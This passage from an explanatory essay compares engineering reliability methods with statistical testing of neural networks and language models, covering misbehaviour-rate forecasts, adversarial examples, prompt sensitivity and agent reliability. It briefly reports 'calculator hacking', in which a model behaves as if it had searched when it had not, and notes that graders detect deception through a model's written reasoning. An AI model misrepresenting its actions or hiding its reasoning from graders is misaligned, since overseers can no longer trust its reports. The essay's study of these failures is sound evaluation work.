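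The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, on the categories where both were available. But it did not beat simply forecasting that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

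Much of this error came from differences between the test set-up and the live service, and the team estimates that a faithful set-up would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Testing more conversations would not have fixed the problem, because a larger sample reduces random error but not any mismatch with real use. The profile also changes over time. Misbehaviour rates in a typical category varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the system's instructions during that time.

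Outsiders have a harder job because they can't see the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The profile is easier to describe for a network with one narrow task, such as estimating the distance to a runway. In that case, weather and flight records can supply the frequencies.

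### Clustered questions and unreliable grades

Developers should report an error bar with each test score. If a model passes a share q of n independent questions, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). A score of 90 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of just under one percentage point, and the usual 95 percent error bar extends about two points either way. For a perfect score the formula gives an error of zero, which is absurd, so the 3/n bound is a better guide. Williams and colleagues handle rare categories by adding half a failure to each count, so 1,000 passes with no failures give an estimated failure rate of about 0.05 percent. That is a reasonable best guess, but a cautious certifier would use the 3/n limit of 0.3 percent, which is six times higher.

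Test questions often come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage or ten rewordings of one request. Results within a group may not be independent, as with the hundred bars from a single melt. If a model always passes or fails a whole group together, 1,000 prompts in groups of ten amount to 100 trials, and a run with no failures puts an upper bound of 3 percent on the failure rate instead of 0.3 percent. When results within a group are only partly correlated, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 180 independent ones.

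Grading introduces errors that a strength test mostly avoids. A testing machine pulls a bar until it breaks and records the force, whereas deciding whether an answer is deceptive takes judgement, which developers usually leave to another model. If the grader catches only half of the real failures, a clean run of n gives a limit on the failure rate of 6/n. The grader can also raise false alarms. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. People can recheck the flagged answers but hardly all the answers that passed, so missed failures are the more serious problem for a certifier. Williams and colleagues point out that graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less openly.

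A narrow function is easier to test here too, because surveyors can measure the distance to a runway and the requirement defines how large an error counts as a failure.

### Estimating rarer failures with fewer tests

Measuring a small failure rate precisely takes even more tests than putting an upper limit on it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million runs. They looked for a way to use fewer runs by studying school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each with different names and numbers. The failures were very unevenly spread. In one problem about coloured juggling balls, about 82 percent of a model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Asked for 2/7 of 84, the model answered 12 instead of 24.

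Once testers know where failures concentrate, they can sample there more heavily and correct for it afterwards. If they ask the 2/7 questions 50 times as often as normal, they count each failure on those questions as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is still right on average, and they see many more failures from the same number of tests. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that learns where to sample, and it cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. But the program needs some failures to learn from. The team left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to study, which are the cases where a certifier most needs help.

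If testers can measure how bad an answer is, they can also approach a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts one such method, subset simulation. For example, testers could keep the worst tenth of the answers, try prompts similar to those that produced them, and repeat. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The team studied runaway length and repetition, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts came from a formula that turns random numbers into text, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

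In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) go further and forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test. Their method resembles fitting a curve to metal strengths. A pass or a fail carries little information, so they measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the unwanted answer each time it receives that prompt. A prompt that seems harmless may have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the unwanted answer. If the model receives 100,000 such prompts, the chance of at least one unwanted answer is about 63 percent.

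They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail is close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The team fits the line to the test's ten highest scores and extends it. To forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts, they read off the score where S equals 1/90,000.

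For misuse, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than grading whole answers. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is an advantage in a safety test, because an estimate that is too low makes the model look safer than it is.

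This extrapolation goes further beyond the data than the one behind an A-basis value. With 100 specimens, an engineer estimates a strength close to that of the weakest bar tested, while Jones and colleagues extend a line through ten points to events a hundred or more times rarer than any in their test. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but they say deployed models handle billions of requests each day, about a million times as many as a thousand test prompts. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not test how accurate the forecasts would be if users changed what they asked.

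## Theory: when a test result holds for cases that were not tested

A count of passes supports a claim only about inputs drawn from the same mix as the test. Aircraft engineers routinely go further. They test a wing under a few loads and then trust it under many untested combinations of gust, fuel and speed, because they have a theory that connects the tested cases to the untested ones. Whether anything similar is possible for a neural network depends on how fast its output can change as its input changes, and on whether anyone can rank its inputs from easy to hard.

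### Parnas on hidden surprises

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas explained why software is harder to trust than the products of older engineering disciplines. Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent years on software for military aircraft, had just resigned from a panel advising the US government on its plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He argued, partly on mathematical grounds, that nobody could make the plan's software trustworthy.

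Continuous functions describe most traditional products, such as beams and springs, so small changes in the input cause correspondingly small changes in the output. As long as its components stay within their normal operating range, such a system therefore "can contain no hidden surprises," in Parnas's words. Engineers test that the components stay in range and rely on continuity for the cases between those they tested.

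Digital systems move between separate states. Early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. A computer chip has far more, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of states and little repetition. If a program switches to a different table of figures below 1,000 feet, a change of one foot can trigger an error that no earlier test reached. Parnas called this a "fundamental difference that will not disappear with improved technology". He discussed mathematical logic as a remedy, since it can handle functions with jumps, but in 1985 it did not yet work for even small software systems.

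### How much one test can cover

Continuity alone guarantees less than Parnas's description suggests. A continuous function has no jumps, but it can be as steep as you like. For example, the stress in a part could be 100 megapascals (MPa) at every load except within a band one newton wide, where it climbs to 1,000 MPa and drops back. The function is still continuous, but a tester who tries loads 100 newtons apart will probably miss the peak. To rule this out, engineers need a number for "correspondingly small".

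Mathematicians call that number a Lipschitz bound. A function f has the bound L if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

Here the distance can be the largest change in any single input. Suppose a test at point x beats the requirement by a margin m. Moving to another point y changes the result by at most L times the distance between them, so every point within a distance m/L of x also meets the requirement. If the stress limit is 300 MPa, the test gives 280 MPa, and stress changes by at most 20 MPa per kilonewton (kN) of load, the test covers every load within 1 kN of the one tested.

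Now take a part that carries three loads, each anywhere from 0 to 10 kN. Suppose stress changes by at most 20 MPa when no load changes by more than 1 kN, and every test leaves a margin of at least 20 MPa. Each test then covers a cube 2 kN on a side. Five cubes fit along each edge of the full range, so 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 tests cover every combination. For d inputs that each have a range W, the general formula is

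number of tests ≈ (WL / 2m)^d

Engineers usually need far fewer than 125 tests, because they know more about metal than a limit on how steeply its response changes with load. In an elastic part that bends only slightly, the stresses from different loads add up. The usual measures of combined stress are then highest at some corner of the range, where each load is at its minimum or maximum. Three loads have eight such corners, so eight tests are enough.

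A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has many more inputs: 784, one for each pixel. Testing every combination of five values per input, as for the loads, would take 5^784 tests, or about 10^548. Even if two brightness levels per pixel were enough, it would take about 10^236.

This count is unfair in one respect, because nearly all those pictures are random speckle that no camera would produce. Real handwriting varies in a limited number of ways, such as slant and thickness. If ten numbers captured all that variation, 5^10 tests would be enough, and a computer could easily run that many (about 10 million). The same reasoning makes an operational design domain attractive. A network that estimates the distance to a runway under six listed conditions would need 5^6, or 15,625, tests.

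But the list of conditions has to be complete, and it may be missing a seventh, such as dirt on the lens. The argument also needs a value for L, which must now cover everything between the outside world and the network's output, including the camera. For a bracket, engineers can calculate L from the theory of elasticity. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much a network's estimate can shift as dusk falls. Testing cannot establish L either, because the steepest slope seen in a test is only a lower bound on L.

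### Steep slopes and discrete choices

Most neural networks are continuous, so Parnas's argument does not apply to them directly, although people sometimes say it does. Multiplying by fixed weights and adding produces no jumps. A unit that outputs its total when that is positive and zero otherwise has a bend at zero but no gap. A chain of continuous operations is also continuous, apart from tiny jumps caused by rounding.

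A network made only of such units has a finite Lipschitz bound, which anyone with the weights can calculate by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs and multiplying these factors together. The bound is often too large to be useful. If each of ten layers could triple a difference, the bound would be 3^10, or 59,049. If the network's output runs from 0 to 1 and a test leaves a margin of 0.5, the test then covers changes in brightness of up to 0.5/59,049, or about 0.0000085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary digital images record brightness in steps of about 0.004, so the test covers only the picture that was tested.

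The true slope is usually much gentler than this product because the layers rarely all stretch the same difference as much as they can. Formal verification can sometimes prove a tighter bound. But the slopes of real networks are still steep enough that experimenters have changed the answers of many image classifiers with alterations too small for a person to notice. Developers can also limit the slope by design. Holding every layer's factor at 1 or below keeps the bound for the whole network at 1 or below, but usually makes the network less accurate.

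Genuine jumps occur when a system turns numbers into decisions. A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so a tiny change in the scores can flip the label when two are nearly tied. Some large models also have jumps inside them, because they send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a small change can alter which ones.

Language models also have discrete inputs. "The valve is now open" and "the valve is not open" differ by one letter, and no sentence lies halfway between them. They are very close if distance is measured by counting the letters that differ, but a good answer to one may be a dangerous answer to the other. The model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and much of its later arithmetic is continuous in those numbers, but ordinary users can't type the points in between. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there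 are about 10^94 possible prompts that are 20 pieces long.

The outputs are discrete too. The model picks one piece of text at a time, based on all the text before it, so a tiny change in a probability can change one word and then the text that follows. This is how differences in rounding produced 80 different answers to the same question in the Thinking Machines experiment. Parnas's description of software fits a language model generating text much better than it fits a network that outputs a distance.

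### Overload tests and what "harder" means

Engineers can also cover many cases with one test if they know which cases are worse. An aircraft's limit load is the largest load its designers expect in service. American rules for airliners, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), require the structure to hold 1.5 times the limit load for at least three seconds without failing. The Code's *Factor of safety* section still gave the factor of 1.5 in February 2026.

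The test works because stress usually rises with load. A wing that survives 1.5 times the limit load should also survive every smaller multiple of the same pattern of forces. Engineers can conclude this without knowing L. The conclusion doesn't extend to a different pattern of forces, or to damage that builds up over thousands of flights.

The 1.5 factor of safety for aircraft came from experience rather than theory. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, trace it to the American military of the early 1930s, when nobody could justify it statistically. Engineers had noticed that aircraft designed with roughly that margin were flying safely, and the factor became a formal requirement in 1934.

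The margin has saved some aircraft but not others. In 1979 a Boeing 727 lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, going beyond its design conditions, and still landed with everyone alive. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust considerably beyond its design limit. Modlin and Zipay also note that the factor was never meant to cover mistakes in the analysis, bad design, variation in the material, or manufacturing errors such as badly drilled holes. Engineers rely on other evidence for those, including design allowables and control of the manufacturing process, so a developer who borrowed only the factor would leave out the more informative evidence.

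Engineers also have to know whether increasing a load makes failure more or less likely. Internal pressure helps a thin tank resist crushing, just as a full drinks can is harder to crush than an empty one. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) tells designers not to apply the safety factor to loads that stabilise the structure, because multiplying the pressure by 1.5 would make the test easier.

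For an AI system, "1.5 times harder" would need a scale on which passing at one level implies passing at every level below it. Fog might not provide one for the runway network, which could cope with dense fog, where the runway lights stand out, but fail in a thin haze that its training data hardly included. How hard teachers consider a mathematics problem isn't a reliable scale either. The model in the juggling-ball problem failed mainly when the fraction was 2/7, which no teacher would rank as much harder than 3/7. An attacker's time is a better scale, since someone with 150 hours can do anything that the same person could do in 100. Even then, a test shows only what the attackers it used found.

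Developers can build such a scale into a small network. If they allow no negative weights between its inputs and its output, and use units whose output never falls as their summed input rises, raising an input to the network can never lower its output. Suppose such a network sets the pressure of a pump from three sensor readings. Running it once with all three readings at their maximum gives the highest pressure it can command. This requires knowing whether raising each input should raise or lower the output, which developers may know for a pump's sensors but not for the pixels of a photograph.

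### Thin shells

Metal structures can surprise engineers too. A thin-walled cylinder, such as the body of a rocket, shortens slightly and smoothly under a load on its end until the wall suddenly folds. This is called buckling, and for decades engineers could not predict when it would happen. Laboratory cylinders sometimes buckled at only 10 percent of the load that theory predicted, according to NASA, and nominally identical cylinders tested by the same researcher buckled at widely different loads.

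Around 1950, theorists worked out that the main cause was small irregularities in the shape of the wall. A loaded cylinder can also rest in buckled shapes at loads well below the theoretical maximum, and a slight dent can be enough to tip it into one. Parnas's account allows for this, because he ruled out surprises only within the normal operating range. But for a thin shell, the limit of that range depends on dents that may be too small to see.

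Designers did not wait for an explanation. They multiplied the theoretical load by an empirical knockdown factor, low enough to sit below nearly all the test results. For a plain metal cylinder under compression, NASA recommends a buckling stress of

σ = 0.605 × γ × E × t/r

where E is the stiffness of the metal, t the thickness of the wall, r the radius of the cylinder and γ the knockdown factor:

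γ = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = √(r/t) / 16

When the radius is 400 times the wall thickness, γ is about 0.36, meaning designers may count on only about 36 percent of the theoretical strength. At 1,000 times the wall thickness, they may count on about 22 percent. Most of the data behind the formula come from cylinders tested between the 1930s and the 1960s, and carefully made modern cylinders often reach 70 to 90 percent of the theoretical strength. If engineers measure the irregularities and include them in a computer model, their predictions are generally within about 5 percent of the test result.

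AI developers could create their own knockdown factor by multiplying each forecast of misbehaviour by the worst ratio between forecast and reality seen so far, which was about 21 in OpenAI's study of simulated deployment. But the shell factor is based on many tests of one simple shape, described mainly by the ratio r/t, and nobody has found a similar ratio for comparing one language model with another. Even for shells, NASA urges caution when a cylinder is more than five times as long as its radius, because nobody has checked the formula by experiment at those lengths.

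### What an optimizer leaves unprotected

Optimization can make this kind of sensitivity worse, as Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt, two British specialists in structural stability, warned in the 1970s. A column built as a lattice of thin bars can buckle as a whole, or one of its bars can buckle alone. Optimizing the column to save weight removes spare strength against either failure, until both would happen at about the same load. The two failures can then reinforce each other, so that a small imperfection sharply reduces the column's strength. A less optimized column, with the two loads well apart, is often less sensitive to imperfections.

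*Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1997) gives an example with a truss, a framework of bars joined at their ends. The program started from a 9-by-9 grid of joints, fixed along the left edge, with 2,040 possible bars. It distributed a set amount of material to make the truss as stiff as possible under a single force pulling down at the middle of the right edge. It measured compliance, which is the force multiplied by the distance the loaded joint moves in the force's direction, so lower compliance means a stiffer truss. The best design used only 12 joints, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski scaled its compliance to 1.00.

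They then applied a force 0.5 percent as large at another joint, in an unfavorable direction. The compliance was more than 8.4. Dividing this by the force shows that the joint would move at least 1,680 times as far as the main joint had moved under the full load. A real truss would fold up long before that, and the simple equations would stop applying. The calculation shows that the truss is too flexible to be safe, not that its bars would break.

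An overload test would have missed the problem. At 1.5 times the planned force, the main joint would move only 1.5 times as far. The optimizer had removed the stiffness that resisted other forces because it did not improve the score.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski repaired the design by changing how it was scored. They kept the 12 joints, allowed a bar between any two of them, and scored stiffness against small forces at every free joint as well as against the planned force. The new truss was only 0.24 percent less stiff under the planned force, and its compliance stayed within about 3 percent of the original best value under any stray force up to a tenth as large. But in three other trusses, which had to resist several separate loads, protecting against stray forces raised the worst compliance under the planned loads by 9 to 56 percent.

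Training a network on deliberately altered examples follows the same idea, as did the random bends that the ST5 team added to its antenna designs. But the truss designers had only 20 directions of movement to consider, two for each of the repaired truss's ten free joints, and their method could account for every small force in all of them at once. An image can change in at least as many directions as it has pixels, and a change in wording has no obvious direction.

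### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the truss, engineers could list the forces that the optimizer had ignored. An optimizer can also come to depend on conditions that nobody thought of as inputs. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex with a chip whose wiring a computer can change. Adrian Thompson let an evolutionary algorithm set the 1,800 bits that controlled a ten-by-ten corner of the chip's cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or external timing components. The program tried each candidate on the real chip for five seconds and scored its output voltage.

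After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly, and only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output. When Thompson held one of them at a constant value, the circuit performed much worse. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which the rules of digital design leave out.

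The circuit handled new frequencies well. It gave one steady output for all frequencies above 4.5 kHz and the other for all frequencies below 1.6 kHz, with a gradual change in between. It was less tolerant of temperature changes. During the evolution the chip had stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and over that range the circuit worked perfectly. At 43.0 °C and at 23.5 °C, its output for one of the two tones flickered part of the time. A tester who varied only the frequency would have found a wide margin and missed the temperature problem.

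Thompson moved the circuit to a different region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 percent. After another 100 generations of evolution there, the population had a perfect circuit again. He doubted that the circuit would work on another chip but did not try one in this paper, although popular retellings often say that it failed on any other chip.

Engineers could calculate the behavior of the ST5 antenna but not of this circuit. Thompson explains that they would have needed equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon in it, which was impractical. Designers normally avoid this problem by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other, so that a much simpler theory holds. The evolutionary process did not enforce those restrictions, and training does not enforce similar ones on a neural network unless its developers build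 them in.

Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring each design on all of them. He hoped this would favour circuits that worked anywhere within the permitted range, but did not promise success, since no set of ten chips could include every combination of conditions under which a circuit might operate.

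## Experiments: how neural networks behave away from tested inputs

Nobody can yet calculate how sharply a large network's output changes between two tested inputs, so researchers measure it. They take an input the network handles well, change one thing about it, and check the answer again. The results depend heavily on who chose the change and on whether researchers examine average scores or single answers.

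### Small changes to a picture

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the smallest change to a correctly labelled picture that would make a network label it differently. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In photographs the change was usually too slight to see, and one well-known classifier labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

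On handwritten digits, these changes caused far more errors than larger random noise did. Changes worked out separately for each picture, typically 0.058 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made one network misclassify every picture in its training set. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent of the pictures.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small, deliberately chosen input changes can fool networks because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Take a unit that adds up n pixels, each multiplied by a weight of either +w or −w. Someone who knows the signs can shift every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the total, which then rises by nεw. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total typically moves by only √n × εw.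 The chosen change therefore has √n times the effect of a random one, or 28 times for an image of a digit with 784 pixels and nearly 400 times for a colour photograph with 150,000 values.

A tester who adds random noise will therefore usually miss these failures, but they will also be rare in ordinary use. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. If nobody can tamper with a runway camera, adversarial examples show that its network is not smooth, but they do not make a failure likely. If attackers can alter the input, a certifier has to treat adversarial images as part of normal use.

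Developers can train a network on adversarial examples, which makes it harder to fool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way, published up to 2024. One standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The most robust network classified 75.28 percent of the pictures correctly under attack and 93.6 percent correctly when they were untouched. The best ordinary network classifies 99.5 percent of the untouched pictures correctly, so the robust one makes about thirteen times as many errors on them. Differences in design explain part of the gap, since the average robust network was 12.0 points behind the best ordinary one but 7.6 points behind ordinary networks of the same or a related design. Training on adversarial examples looks like a poor trade for a system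 that never meets an attacker. The 75 percent also holds only for the attacks in the test, and a better attack could lower it.

A certificate guarantees that no attack up to a given size can change the label. Developers calculate that size from a Lipschitz bound, using the winning label's lead over the runner-up as the margin. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best recent results. Its largest CIFAR-10 network labelled 92.7 percent of the pictures correctly, and 81.7 percent were both correct and certified to a distance of 36 steps. That distance covers a change of 36 steps in one colour value, or of about two thirds of a step in all 3,072 values at once. The attacks in Bunzel's comparison can go about twelve times as far. At 108 steps, the share of pictures both correct and certified falls to 55.8 percent. On ImageNet, which is harder and has a thousand categories, the best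 network was correct on 57.0 percent and certified on 41.2 percent at 36 steps.

These guarantees are improving as networks grow. At a larger distance, quadrupling the network's width raised the certified share from 22.9 to 30.0 percent in one of Hu and colleagues' comparisons. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the design behind most language models, with certificates of comparable size. Transformers multiply parts of the input by one another, so their slope can grow without limit, like the slope of x². Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows only that a label is stable, so a network can have one for a picture it confidently mislabels.

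### Small changes to a prompt

With text, experimenters make changes that preserve the meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, odd spacing, stray characters or irrelevant phrases to questions from standard tests, or had another model reword them. Reviewers judged that 99.8 percent of the sampled changes kept everything needed to answer. Another model did most of this reviewing, and people checked the riskiest kinds of change. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost to the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

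| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Stray characters before and after | Added phrases | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters lowered the smallest of these models' scores by a fifth and hardly affected the two commercial models, both from 2025. Damaged words lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the losses may be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss on three kinds of damaged text only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

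They also tested combinations of changes on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than either change alone, and the order of the changes mattered. The losses did not simply add up, as the stresses from two loads on an elastic part do, so testers could not have predicted a pair's effect from the effects of the single changes.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise a good objection to much of the older work on this subject. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, they argue that rigid scoring often marks a correct answer wrong because its format is unexpected. They gave Gemma-2 a set of science questions with 12 different wordings of the instructions. Under a common automatic scoring method, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether the answers were right,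 the standard deviation was half a point. However, many individual answers still varied between right and wrong, even though the average score was steady. When people graded answers to 300 questions from six tests, each asked in all 12 wordings, only 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict every time. On a test of very hard science questions, only 52 percent did.

Newer models seem steadier, although the evidence is mixed. According to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), larger models are less sensitive than smaller ones in the same family. Training models to follow instructions also reduces sensitivity, as does including even one worked example in the prompt. Models that send text through only some of their sub-networks tend to be more sensitive than those that use the whole network, which would make sense if switching between sub-networks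 causes jumps. However, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which training raised average performance but left most of the sensitivity in place.

Repeating a test with the same prompt can make a model look dependable without revealing how it responds to a slightly different prompt. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers gave models the same genetic data and asked for the 20 most relevant genes, using two prompts with nearly the same wording. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they received the same prompt, but the lists for the two prompts had little in common.

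Irrelevant detail lowers a model's accuracy more than a typo does. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote sixty graduate-level economics problems and a second version of each with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Thirty-eight models answered both versions several times. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason before answering lost 11.4 points and models without that mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Models lost 17.6 points on the problems they themselves had rated easiest and 6.1 on those they had rated hardest, partly because they already failed many of the hardest ones every time.

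A reviewer would have had trouble spotting these errors, because the final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often as before. *DAGGER* (2026) describes a similar experiment with school mathematics in Bangla, where irrelevant details lowered reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points and some other models' scores by up to 41. Reasoning may help in some settings, but neither experiment suggests that it solves the problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers a clue to the mechanism. It looked inside a small reasoning model and found that the model gave far more weight to the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly.

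### New conditions

Fog or a new camera can alter a picture far more than an attacker would. These are examples of distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs in training and those in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes three ways it can arise. The training data may have gaps, or developers may have trained on simulations that differ from the real world. The mix of cases can also change, as when a hospital that treats mainly veterans adopts a network trained on a university hospital's patients. Networks tend to make more errors on cases that were rare in training, so their error rate rises when those cases become common.

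A network may also have learned the wrong cue. The National Academies mention a network that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. It could pass any number of tests on photographs in which bears stand in snow and dogs do not.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 comparison of 36 vision models, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Random disturbances made the models fail 8 percent of the time on average, while a standard set of corruptions, including blur, noise and fog, did so 26 percent of the time. The failure rate under corruptions was below 10 percent for the best model and 57 percent for the worst. Two models failed at rates of 7.4 and 7.5 percent under random disturbances, but 39 and 22 percent under corruptions. The retinal networks presented the same difficulty with a new type of camera.

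Testers should add fog and blur to the test, but the results apply only to the conditions they thought of. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit similarly seemed reliable until he changed the temperature. The National Academies add that new kinds of object appear on roads and in hospitals even when a system stays within its stated conditions.

### Uneven skill across similar tasks

Success on a hard task is a much less reliable sign that a neural network can do an easier one than it is for a person. People who manage the harder task can nearly always manage the easier one, so examiners let some tests stand in for others. A pilot who lands well in a strong crosswind, for example, rarely has to prove that they can land in calm air.

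Akimitsu's sixty problems were all at graduate level, yet the models, taken together, solved one of them on 98.7 percent of attempts and another on 0.3 percent. Akimitsu did not have people rate the problems, so students might also have found the second one much harder. The models' own difficulty ratings identified the hardest problems but were almost no help in predicting which of the others they would solve. The models scored about 67 percent on the quarter of problems they rated easiest, 68 percent on the next quarter, 59 percent on the third, and 38 percent on the quarter they rated hardest.

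The juggling-ball problem is cleaner evidence of unevenness because its failures are concentrated on one fraction. This unevenness is a reason to be careful about using professional exams as evidence about AI. Examiners chose questions that predict what a person can do in the rest of the subject, but somebody would have to show that the same questions predict what a model can do.

### Larger models and longer tasks

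The best evidence for smoothness concerns averages. As developers add computing power and training data, a language model's average loss falls along a fairly regular curve, which they can use to forecast the loss of a larger model before training it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) accepted that performance on many tasks improves predictably, but described exceptions. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

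Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^10:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
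| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is correct, accuracy on single digits could improve steadily from one model to the next while the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. The score would show no jump if the test gave credit for each correct digit.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that finer scoring smooths out some jumps in performance but not others. Zhao and colleagues trained models with different random seeds and found that some of the remaining jumps come from chance in training.

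If the jump comes from the scoring rule, a developer can predict it by tracking the chance of getting each digit right, which is useful to a certifier. The jump is still real, though, because someone who needs a correct ten-digit number can't use one with only nine digits right.

If a long task has 100 steps and every step must succeed, a system that is 99.9 percent reliable per step has about a 90 percent chance of finishing. At 99 percent per step, the chance is about 37 percent. A change in conditions could therefore ruin the whole task even if its effect on each step is too small to show up clearly in single-step tests. Real systems can do better than this if they notice a mistake and try again, or worse if an early mistake misleads every later step.

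Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. To measure outcome consistency, they ran each task several times, found its success rate p, and averaged (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0, although both complete 50 percent. They also measured what happens when a tool fails, when a database returns its columns in a different order, or when the user phrases the request differently.

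Over 24 months of model releases, reliability on these measures improved far less than accuracy did. The comparison predates the strongest current agents. The overall score is an equally weighted average of several quite different properties, so it can show a trend but not a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues left safety violations out of the average because including them would still let an agent look good if it behaved well 99 percent of the time and caused a disaster in the other 1 percent.

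### Steady averages and unstable answers

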